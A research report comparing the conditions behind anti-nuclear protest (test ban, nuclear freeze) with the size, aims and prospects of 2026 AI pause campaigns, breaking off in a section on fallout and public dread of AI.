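# Whether the conditions that empowered anti-nuclear protest exist for AI pause campaigns

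## What did anti-nuclear protest achieve, and which conditions are credited for it?

Anti-nuclear protest is organized public pressure on governments to limit, stop testing or give up nuclear weapons. In *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear*, the historian Lawrence Wittner (2009) counts three waves since the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. Atomic scientists led the first in the late 1940s. The second, from 1954 to 1963, opposed nuclear testing, and the third, in the early 1980s, opposed new missiles and the arms race as a whole. Historians of the movement credit the second wave with helping bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and the third with helping return the United States to arms control.

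AI pause campaigns, which want the development of the most advanced AI systems banned or temporarily halted, now cite that record as a model. The nuclear freeze rally of June 1982 inspired the "Freeze AI Now" walkout of October 2026. The precedent's usefulness depends on how much the protests changed and whether the conditions that made them effective also exist for AI.

### The three waves

Many of the first campaigners had helped build the bomb. In the fall of 1945, veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program, founded the Federation of American Scientists, which had some 3,000 members at its height, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. Albert Einstein headed a smaller allied committee, and pacifists and supporters of world government joined in. The campaigners wanted international control of atomic energy, and they mostly lobbied officials and tried to educate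 the public.

For a short time governments took the idea seriously. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly of all dangerous nuclear work. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The reasons they give for the plan's failure include the onset of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and a Soviet belief that the plan would lock in American dominance. The wave lasted only a few years. The sociologist David Meyer says in *How to Save the World* that it ended when Western fear of the Soviet Union outgrew fear of nuclear war.

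The second wave had a narrower target, the testing of hydrogen bombs in the open air. These tests produced fallout, radioactive material that drifts and settles on land, food and people. In the United States, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) ran an advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. It called for all countries to suspend testing immediately as a first step toward wider arms control. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament marched between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, published in Peace Magazine, reports that these marches drew as many as 150,000 people at their height.

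In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a moratorium on nuclear tests. Public concern was a key factor, according to the Arms Control Association's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*. The moratorium held for almost three years. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure for new tests on both sides of the Cold War, including American pressure to try out small battlefield weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of August 1961, and the United States and Britain soon did the same.

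An activist working in private helped bring about the second step. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and a founder of SANE, carried messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and helped write the conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave at American University in June 1963. In July, negotiators took only 12 days to agree on a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests allowed them to avoid the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. But testing moved underground, where Meyer notes that the number of explosions rose. The public also lost interest once fallout was no longer a major worry, which Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* counts among the treaty's limits.

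Protest revived at the end of the 1970s, when détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers, broke down. President Ronald Reagan's weapons build-up and warlike language added to the alarm, as did American plans to station new intermediate-range missiles in Europe. To show how deep the fear went, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) cites a September 1981 Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility and 30 percent thought the chances of it were good or certain. Huge demonstrations in Western Europe opposed both the American cruise and Pershing missiles, due to arrive in late 1983, and the Soviet SS-20 missiles already in place.

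The American movement rallied around the nuclear freeze. Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and peace groups published the proposal in April 1980. On June 12, 1982, its supporters filled Central Park in New York. Wittner puts the crowd at nearly a million. Cortright and Solomon (2023), in *Time for a Transnational Uprising Against a Reckless Escalation*, give a million in the text and 750,000 in a photograph caption. None of the three says who counted. The referendum results are more certain. In the fall of 1982, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes this vote, which covered about a third of the electorate, as the largest referendum on a single issue in American history. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72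 percent.

New arms talks followed, then a treaty in December 1987 that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. A negotiated freeze never came.

### Why protest comes and goes

Nuclear weapons have been dangerous since 1945, but large protests against them have been only occasional. Meyer offers an explanation that does not depend on the activists' skill or determination. Some people are always campaigning. Hardly anyone noticed when activists marched to a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in August 2023, the same summer as a big-budget film about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Pictures of the march show a couple of dozen activists.

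In Meyer's account, political opportunity is what varies. The term covers features of politics outside a movement's control that make protest more likely to grow or succeed. For nuclear weapons, the most important of these has been elite division, meaning open disagreement among officials and experts. Experts always disagree to some extent, but they usually keep the argument private because each faction trusts that officials will hear it and that nobody will make a gross mistake. Appealing to the public is slow and unpredictable, so a faction tries it when it finds itself shut out. Meyer borrows this point from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who observed that the losers in any fight have an interest in bringing in new players. The trigger can be a new weapon, new knowledge of a danger (as with fallout), or a sharp change in policy (such as the American retreat from arms talks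 around 1980).

Once the argument is public, existing institutions join in through their usual work. Clergy write pastoral letters, teachers design courses, and politicians look for alternatives to offer. A coalition that broad can hold together only around a demand short enough to fit on a placard, though its members may mean different things by it. In the late 1960s, some opponents of antiballistic missiles wanted to preserve deterrence, which they thought such defenses would upset, while others saw the campaign as a step toward ending the arms race.

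When governments respond to protest by opening talks, softening their language or signing an agreement, protest seems less urgent. The danger may be as great as before, but if institutions seem able to manage it, the effort of staging mass protest is harder to justify. The years after 1963 fit this pattern well, although the Vietnam War and exhaustion also drew activists away. Meyer adds that arms control has at times protected the arms race from its critics, because a government that is negotiating can say it wants what the protesters want.

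### How protest reached policy

Wittner makes a stronger claim than Meyer does. In a talk summarized by the Wilson Center, he argued that each of the three waves led directly to changes in government policy around the world, by ruling out options such as the first use of nuclear weapons and forcing leaders to pursue others. That is hard to sustain for the 1940s, since the main proposal of that period collapsed. His evidence is much better for the 1980s, because he interviewed the officials the protesters were trying to influence.

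In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (1998) used multivariate statistical analysis and case studies to examine American decisions to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. He found that protest was a significant source of those decisions, but this does not show that protest produced the agreements.

Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, argues that protest matters most when governments are setting their agenda, and that it can work then in two ways. It can push a government to do something, even if not what the protesters propose. Knopf reads the freeze campaign this way, since the Reagan administration never accepted the freeze but began talks with the Soviet Union earlier than it had intended. Protest can also persuade a government to put one proposal ahead of others. President Dwight Eisenhower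 was open to arms control but had his own favorite ideas, and protest at home and abroad persuaded his administration that a halt to nuclear testing had to come first. Knopf finds that outsiders have little influence over the details once serious negotiations begin, but that they can matter again when a treaty goes to the Senate and a president needs votes.

Marches and referendums put pressure on politicians through public opinion, while quieter efforts give members of Congress and sympathetic officials arguments to use against their colleagues. In the Cold War, some groups also had contacts in Moscow, like those Cousins used.

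Knopf took part in the freeze protests as a student, and Cortright counts himself among those who believe activism shifted policy. Both may be right, but their sympathies are a reason to give extra weight to diaries, budget votes and the testimony of officials who opposed the movement. All three are plentiful for the Reagan years.

### Reagan's change of course

Reagan took office in January 1981 with a team that distrusted arms control. Wittner writes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that by November the administration, counting Reagan, included 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, which had led the opposition to President Jimmy Carter's arms agreements. According to Knopf, the administration planned to delay new talks until it had completed a massive round of weapons modernization.

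European protest had an effect first. On November 18, 1981, Reagan announced the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles for Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own intermediate-range missiles. One arms control official later said the administration had made the offer so that talks would fail and deployment could go ahead, but other officials denied this. Everyone whose recollections Wittner collected tied the proposal to anti-nuclear feeling, and Reagan traced it to the demonstrations in Western Europe. On the night of the announcement, an assistant secretary of state told a leading British campaigner, with a chuckle, that the idea came from the protesters' banners.

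Domestic pressure for a nuclear freeze rose in the spring of 1982. In March, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution. Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, chaired a White House group to fight it and told officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. Reagan wrote in his diary on April 3 that the argument over a freeze was "heating up" and that he favored reductions first and a freeze afterward (Reagan 1982, *Diary Entry*).

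Two weeks later, Reagan told the protesters on the radio, "I'm with you," and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." In the same broadcast he rejected the freeze because, he said, it would make a Soviet lead permanent (Reagan Library, 1982). His language thus changed well before his policy did. In November he was still claiming that foreign agents had helped to start the freeze campaign, which a declassified FBI report contradicted the following March.

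Congress applied stronger pressure in December 1982 by withholding money to build the MX, a new long-range missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway wrote in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (1983) that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation. Congress eventually paid for 50 of the 200 missiles the administration wanted. McFarlane later told Wittner that the White House needed political support to get appropriations, and that this support required "an arms control policy worthy of the name." Strategic arms talks were under way by mid-1982, and in March 1983 Secretary of State George Shultz persuaded Reagan to set aside the zero option and propose equal numbers of missiles on each side.

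That fall, as demonstrations spread across Western Europe, Reagan startled Shultz by suggesting that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. In a televised speech on relations with Moscow on January 16, 1984, he said that the two countries had common interests and that "the foremost among them is to avoid war and reduce the level of arms" (Reagan Library, 1984). The Soviet news agency dismissed the speech as propaganda. Reagan's campaign strategist, Richard Wirthlin, still regarded fear of nuclear war as a "huge vulnerability" in that year's election.

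Judged by its demand for a freeze, the movement achieved little. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but it was nonbinding and amendments had muddled its wording. The Senate rejected a similar one. NATO went ahead with its new missiles, military spending grew, and in November 1984 Reagan easily defeated Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze. The missile treaty of 1987 came only after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow. It eliminated a class of weapons that a freeze would have left in place, but it did nothing about testing or long-range missiles. Wittner writes that the freeze campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s, because the United States and the Soviet Union had by then stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. That assessment is generous, because the Soviet Union was collapsing in those years and it is hard to say how much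 of the restraint was due to a movement that had faded from view in the late 1980s.

### Who else could claim the credit

President George H. W. Bush gave the opposing view in 1992, saying that the government had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that strength had brought the Soviet Union to terms. Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* argues more carefully that the 1984 speech was a tactical adjustment within a strategy Reagan had held since the 1970s, to rebuild American power first and negotiate afterward. The radio address of April 1982 gives this some support, since it already follows that order. The MX missile fits the argument less well, because Shultz and other officials said that an agreement became more attractive to them when they failed to build the missile in large numbers, which means they were negotiating without all the strength they had planned to have.

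Other explanations concern Reagan himself. At a book launch for Wittner, Ambassador James Goodby accepted that public pressure had affected policy in the 1980s but objected that Reagan was already the most anti-nuclear president since the bomb appeared, and that Wittner had neglected career diplomats (Wilson Center, *Book Launch--Toward Nuclear Abolition*). Beth Fischer argues that Reagan's own views changed in late 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, a television film showed a nuclear attack on the United States, and the NATO exercise Able Archer alarmed Moscow. Arms Control Wonk (2009) also favors the Able Archer scare as an explanation, but concedes that the evidence is indirect.

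The events of late 1983 may well explain the speech of January 1984, but they cannot explain the zero option of 1981 or the radio address of 1982, which both came as protest was rising. Some of the rival causes are also hard to separate from the movement. Public opinion influences presidents partly through election-year motives, and the freeze campaign had helped create the audience for the television film. Gorbachev said his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups. Peace Magazine's review of *Toward Nuclear Abolition* accepts Wittner's case but points out that Gorbachev also had economic reasons to disarm, which Wittner did not analyze.

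Leaders seldom admit to yielding to protest, so their own accounts are weak evidence of its influence. On the day of his 1984 speech, Reagan wrote in his diary that it was meant to counter Soviet propaganda that the United States did not sincerely want peace. The passage, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, does not mention protesters. Meyer therefore recommends looking for changes in budgets, weapons programs, doctrine and negotiations that make little sense without the protests. This method requires judging what governments would otherwise have done. For 1981 to 1984, the most defensible judgment is that protest brought talks forward, limited one major weapon and changed what a president could say, but that the treaties needed a willing partner in Moscow.

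### What a single precedent can show

Even a secure explanation of the nuclear case would cover only one technology. Hatz notes two difficulties that scholars in this field acknowledge: there is only one case, and nobody can rerun history without the factor being studied. She also lists large differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware that states controlled from early on. AI is fast-changing software with uses across the economy. Private companies lead its development, and there is no agreement on its risks comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima.

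She concludes that the comparison remains useful for purposes that do not require the two to be alike. People can use concepts such as deterrence and verification to describe how rivals behave, and can avoid repeating failed arrangements such as the Baruch Plan. The comparison also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once considered handing atomic energy to an international authority. The literature she reviewed covers strategy, institutions and safety regulation, but protest movements are not among her four categories, so it offers little direct guidance on whether marches would work.

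The same caution applies to any list of conditions drawn from the three waves. Several conditions were present together in both 1963 and 1982, and nobody can say which of them was indispensable. The atomic scientists of the 1940s had prestige and a terrifying subject but still did not get what they asked for. Meeting a condition therefore does not guarantee that an AI campaign will succeed, and a campaign that lacks one loses a known advantage but may find a substitute.

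### The conditions

With those reservations, eight conditions recur in the history or in arguments about it.

- People dreaded the harm, and campaigners could point to evidence of it. Pressure for a test ban was strong while fallout was in the air and weakened when the tests went underground.
- Giving the activity up cost the public little. Nobody used a nuclear test in daily life, so a supporter of the ban had to weigh only a possible loss of military advantage.
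- Someone identifiable could grant the demand. Meyer observes that far fewer people have direct influence over nuclear weapons than over most policy, and in 1963 three governments were enough to make the treaty.
- The demand was concrete. "Stop testing" and "freeze" told supporters what they were asking for and told governments what would count as an answer.
- Campaigners had a reply to the argument that restraint would help an adversary. The freeze bound both superpowers, which made it difficult to dismiss as surrender. Critics still doubt that the reply is sufficient: the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that disarmament activism presses much harder on democracies than on dictatorships.
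- Credible experts dissented in public. Scientists who had worked on the bomb gave the first wave its authority, and Forsberg's own training in defense policy helped the freeze.
- The opponents were beatable. The administration had the presidency, the military and a large publicity effort, and it still lost most of the MX.
- Support crossed party lines. The freeze resolution in the Senate had a sponsor from each party, and in 1980 the proposal won 59 percent of the vote in Massachusetts districts that also chose Reagan.

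## Who campaigns for an AI pause, and how large are their protests?

A handful of young organizations campaign for an AI pause. Their largest reported rally drew about 1,000 people, while estimates for the nuclear freeze rally in New York on June 12, 1982, range from 750,000 to a million.

### From an open letter to street protest

The demand for a pause started among experts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Well-known researchers signed, but the laboratories did not pause. PauseAI began the same year to take the demand to the public. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people attended its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's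 London office.

Growth was slow at first, partly because most people who feared an AI catastrophe preferred to work inside laboratories and governments. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this "inside game" with President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and Britain's AI Security Institute, though the Trump administration rescinded the order. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's independent American counterpart, said turnouts were low because people who understand the issue tend not to like protesting. In the summer of 2025, a PauseAI protest in London still drew only a few dozen people.

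A few activists then escalated to hunger strikes. Michaël Trazzi, frustrated by a brief PauseAI protest he had attended, spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. Futurism reported that Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand than before, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

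### What the groups want

The groups that took to the streets in 2026 do not all want the same thing.

- PauseAI wants a worldwide pause on developing the most advanced AI, eventually under a binding treaty. It is a federation of national chapters, and its members may not break the law at its events.
- Stop AI, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and is readier to use civil disobedience.
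- Stop the AI Race, which Trazzi helps organize, has a single request for company heads. Stop The AI Race asks each of them to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other laboratory does the same.
- Pull the Plug, a British group, concentrates on the harm AI already does. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in late 2025. They want citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops.
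- Irreplaceable, an American nonprofit launched in August 2026, wants a freeze on AI development while Congress writes rules.

Only the first three are strictly pause campaigns. Irreplaceable's freeze comes close, but people can march with Pull the Plug to protect artists' copyright or oppose a data center without having a view on frontier models.

PauseAI is short of money. In mid-2026 its leaders said the federation had run on less than $600,000 since 2023, across more than 15 countries. They had expected to run out in October, until a donation extended their funding by about two months. The British chapter costs around £100,000 a year to run. In early 2026 it could count on about 20 volunteers for regular work behind the scenes and perhaps 100 who would reliably turn up when asked.

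### Counting the crowds of 2026

On February 28, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march past technology companies' offices in King's Cross, London. PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300" marchers and called it the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including an assembly afterward, so both numbers may be right. PauseAI UK later called its own figure highly uncertain because the crowd had grown too big for anyone to see all at once.

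Crowd estimates for the San Francisco march on March 21 vary more widely. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens", while Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The organizers' event page lists 189 attendees, which probably reflects registrations more than a head count. Trazzi claimed it was the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Stop the AI Race drew a larger crowd when it marched again on July 11, from OpenAI to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported "hundreds" at that march.

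Public attention jumped in September after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of extinction. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. Yet on September 17, when interest was at its height, Torrez counted only about two dozen protesters outside a large software conference (*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026).

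PauseAI's London rally on November 21 drew around 1,000 people and was the group's largest so far by its own description, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). Mills does not say who counted the crowd, so the figure is a weak basis for estimating growth. Mills also reports that hundreds marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on December 5 behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The organizers, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, made demands about state control of AI and of data center construction. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. In Stockholm, several hundred people gathered to support PauseAI's Swedish chapter, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026),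 an AI-written summary of other outlets' reports.

### The walkout that invoked 1982

The most explicit attempt to repeat the nuclear freeze campaign came on October 20, when Irreplaceable called on Americans to walk out of work and class. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* says that experts called a nuclear freeze naive, but that a million people filled Central Park and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." "They walked out in 1982," it adds. "Now it's our turn." The accompanying photograph shows marchers with anti-nuclear banners in New York in 2022, on the fortieth anniversary of the Central Park rally.

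The slogan is historically imprecise. June 12, 1982, was a Saturday, so few people had work or school to walk out of, and the missile treaty came five years later, under a new Soviet leader. The slogan also leaves out most of what the freeze campaign did. The rally was the visible part of a large network that had grown within institutions with their own members and meeting rooms. Town meetings in Vermont had voted for the freeze that March. Physicians for Social Responsibility had been telling audiences what a nuclear explosion would do to their own city. Catholic bishops were writing the pastoral letter they issued in 1983, and several unions supported the campaign. This network could put a question on the ballot in ten states.

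Irreplaceable's partners are the best evidence that AI campaigns are acquiring something similar. The partners, 18 at first and later 22, include National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses; the Sunrise Movement, which organizes young people on climate change; Women's March; and the consumer group Public Citizen. Such groups have staff, mailing lists and experience organizing protests, which PauseAI has had to build from nothing. Irreplaceable's founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and leaders of national unions, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

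Some partners also have grievances of their own, which usually give people a stronger reason to keep protesting than someone else's cause does. Health care workers planned protests across the country for September 4, after Montefiore Medical Center in New York laid off 12 veteran nurses and replaced them with AI-powered software. *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026) reports that the nurses had recently gone on strike to win a contract with protections against automation. But the September protesters wanted limits on AI in patient care and a single-payer health system, neither of which would require Anthropic or OpenAI to stop training models.

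Turnout on October 20 was modest at the protests reporters covered. KQED found about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported dozens at SUNY Purchase, a state college north of New York City, where students talked about entry-level jobs and the decline of reading and writing. KQED reported that activists rallied across 50 cities and campuses. Two dozen people at each of 50 sites would total about 1,200, and even 100 at each would total only 5,000.

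In fairness to the organizers, Irreplaceable was about two months old, and a Tuesday walkout is harder to join than a weekend march. But lending its name to a web page takes an organization almost no effort. The freeze's partners passed resolutions, preached sermons and collected signatures for ballot measures, and similar work by the AI coalition's partners would be evidence that it is more than a list. Its 22 partners include no religious bodies, and the only national union is the nurses'.

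### How long would it take to reach a million?

PauseAI UK said in early 2026 that attendance at its protests had been doubling about every seven months. If attendance kept growing at that rate from the 1,000 people at the November rally, it would reach a million in September 2032, after about ten doublings over 70 months. That would be late by the campaigners' own reckoning, because many of September's recruits had joined after hearing warnings of possible extinction by the end of the decade.

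The projected date of a million-person protest depends heavily on which crowd estimates are used. If attendance grew from 300 at the London march in February to 1,000 at the November rally, it doubled about every five months, which would bring the date forward to early 2031. With Pull the Plug's estimate of 500 for the February march, the doubling time is almost nine months and the date moves to early 2034. The second calculation compares a whole day's attendance with a rally's, but the three-year difference comes entirely from the disputed February count.

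PauseAI UK has itself warned against taking the seven-month figure literally. Its February 2025 protest was unusually small because the main organizer was busy that month. About half the marchers in February 2026 came with Pull the Plug, so some of the growth over that year came from marching with another group.

Growth could be much faster than the trend, since movements often grow in jumps. Forsberg's freeze proposal appeared in April 1980, and the Central Park rally followed 26 months later. At PauseAI's growth rate, 1,000 people would become about 13,000 in that time. AI campaigns can grow in jumps too. In September 2026, sign-ups rose more in a week than they had in years.

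The movement could also stall. The first recruits to any cause are the easiest to find, and signing up takes much less effort than marching. Success can be just as damaging, if Meyer is right that protest loses urgency once governments appear to be dealing with the danger. A summit on AI or a voluntary agreement among the companies might end the protests without stopping any training runs.

### Extinction, or everything at once?

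Campaigners disagree about how to grow their movement. Some want a coalition of everyone with a complaint about AI, while others want to campaign only on the danger of extinction.

Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that talk of extinction will not bring hundreds of people to a protest. He thinks concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers will, and he attributes these problems to a few unaccountable investors and executives having too much power. He argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the groups with organized supporters will shape what it passes. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but believes campaigners must reach it by "side roads", through other issues. A 2025 survey by the group Seismic gives them some support, because extinction ranked last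 among the public's worries about AI.

The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement. He expects a broad coalition to abandon the issue of extinction risk as soon as legislators start bargaining, since the causes that draw crowds, such as halting data centers, would do little to reduce that risk. He also thinks safety advocates would be risking their two main assets, their credibility as experts and the public's general support for regulation. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer he worries that allies with a poor grasp of the subject would overwhelm the experts, and gave arguments over data centers' water use as an example.

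The year's protests are some evidence against McCoy's prediction, though not conclusive. Hundreds came to the July march in San Francisco, which had a very narrow demand, a conditional pause. The novelist Robin Sloan, who marched, wrote that he came because he admired that demand and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general (Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). PauseAI's November rally for a moratorium also appears to have drawn more people than the broader march two weeks later. However, both broad efforts were new, and the walkout reached dozens of places where no AI protester had been before.

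PauseAI tries to combine the two approaches. It welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept a pause as the remedy, and its leaders think the group's name helps keep it from drifting away from that demand. A director of its Australian chapter estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other harms. PauseAI's leaders wrote that at the assembly after the February march, people who had come because of present harms arrived at the idea of a pause on their own. A participant disputes this, saying that each table only listed its worries, nobody changed their mind, and the organizing groups had settled on the pause beforehand.

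The nuclear freeze coalition was also broad, but its members agreed on the remedy even though their reasons differed. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, makes a similar point about the climate movement, whose many factions all want to limit warming. Today's AI coalition lacks that agreement. Nurses who win a better contract and neighbors who block a data center have achieved their goals, and they have no strong reason to keep marching for a treaty on frontier models.

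Despite their differences, PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence after a threat led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices in late 2025. PauseAI condemned it again after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026.

### Building capacity before an opening

PauseAI's leaders expect a treaty to come from a sudden event, such as a serious accident involving AI, rather than from the movement's steady growth. They think such an event would briefly make governments willing to consider things they had ruled out. They argue that a movement can use this opening only if it already has trained organizers, local chapters and contacts among politicians and journalists. They also say politicians have told them they need more public support. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, asked for this at a conference PauseAI held there in February 2026, where she agreed with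 the group's position.

Sceptics reply that small protests seldom grow into large ones. Meyer's couple of dozen marchers at Oak Ridge are a fair example. One reader who wanted PauseAI UK to keep its funding tried to quantify its hopes for a march of a million people in London. He gave a 50 percent chance that attendance would keep doubling, a 10 percent chance of a suitable warning event and a 10 percent chance that the government would then respond, for a combined chance of 0.5 percent.

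The chapter replied that the last two chances are not independent, because a government is far more likely to act once a frightening event has happened and a million people are protesting. It also put the chance of such an event closer to 30 percent. If the government then had a 50 percent chance of responding, the result would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. The two sides' estimates differ by a factor of 15, almost entirely because of guesses about events that have never occurred.

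The history of the nuclear freeze campaign partly supports PauseAI's argument. The campaign did depend on capacity that existed before the alarm of the early 1980s, but most of that capacity belonged to churches, town governments and professional bodies set up for other purposes. This suggests that the nurses' union may help an AI campaign more than several new PauseAI chapters would.

The theory had a first, small test in September 2026, when an opening came and tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI. Ten weeks later, about 1,000 people attended its London rally. Even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000 and everyone at the rally was a new recruit, no more than one in twenty of the new recruits attended.

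## Is harm from AI as visible and as dreaded as radioactive fallout?

Few people could see fallout, but it frightened millions of parents because scientists could detect it in milk and in children's teeth. No comparable measurement exists for any harm from AI. The few studies that rate AI by the standard method for comparing hazards suggest that people find it more unfamiliar than terrifying. The AI grievance with the most voter support is opposition to nearby data centers, which residents object to mainly for reasons unrelated to what the computers are used for.

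### From the Pacific to the milk bottle

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in the Bravo test. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive coral dust fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was outside the danger zone the United States had declared. All 23 crewmen developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. Japanese inspectors found radioactive tuna in the markets, and a petition against hydrogen bombs collected tens of millions of signatures.

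The crew saw white ash fall on their deck. Fallout reached most other people in amounts too small to see or taste, often in rain. Scientists worried especially about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that nuclear explosions produce and hardly exists in nature. It is chemically similar to calcium, so living things absorb it much as they absorb calcium. It settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, and some of it passes into their milk. When children drink the milk, the strontium-90 is built into their growing bones and teeth, where it gives off radiation for decades.

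According to Missouri Encyclopedia, the Atomic Energy Commission was already testing milk for fallout in 1955, under the name "Project Sunshine", chosen to deflect attention, and a Public Health Service report the next year suggested that the St. Louis area was a "hot spot". In March 1958, local scientists and citizens founded the Committee for Nuclear Information. More than half of its 185 charter members were women, and the members included 36 doctors, nine Christian ministers and three rabbis.

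That year the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that scientists collect baby teeth. These teeth form around the time of birth and fall out about six years later, so each one records the strontium a child absorbed as an infant. The committee's booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, told parents that the teeth their children were losing were an "irreplaceable source of scientific information".

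The physician Louise Reiss directed the survey. Volunteers, mostly women, collected teeth and information about each donor through schools, churches, libraries and dentists' offices. A laboratory at Washington University crushed the teeth and measured their radiation. Children received a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science." By the time the survey ended in 1969, it had collected more than 300,000 teeth, and researchers had begun similar studies in New York, Los Angeles, Montreal, Japan and Germany.

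In 1963 the survey reported that children's uptake of strontium-90 had risen thirty-fold since 1951. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* says that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. The higher figure cannot have influenced the test ban, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969.

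Other claims about the survey's influence also need care. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits it with persuading Kennedy to sign the treaty, but the timing of its announcement can't establish that. Missouri Encyclopedia says the survey and local activism probably contributed to Eisenhower's halt to testing. But the halt began in October 1958 and the laboratory did not open until 1961, so the survey's measurements played no part in it. The clearest link to policy is that Eric Reiss, a professor of medicine and Louise Reiss's husband, presented the findings to the Senate in support of the 1963 treaty.

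Women Strike for Peace built a parents' campaign around such measurements. On November 1, 1961, two months after the Soviet Union resumed testing, thousands of women in dozens of American cities went on a one-day strike from their homes and jobs. They brought children and baby carriages and carried placards demanding pure milk. A mother could make that demand without having an opinion on deterrence or Soviet intentions. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave much of the credit for the test ban to the group, along with SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling, who had organized a scientists' petition.

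The baby teeth showed exposure to strontium-90 but not illness, and scientists disagreed about how much harm such small doses would do. Sixty years later, Mangano, Gaus and colleagues (2023) were still working on that question in *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths*. People could not see the harm, but the measurements made it personal by showing that strontium-90 was inside children whose parents had never agreed to it. It had almost no source other than bombs, so its origin was clear.

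### How much do people dread AI?

From the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why people fear some hazards more than their death tolls would suggest. They asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, businesspeople and risk experts to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether science understands it. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers reduced them to two dimensions.

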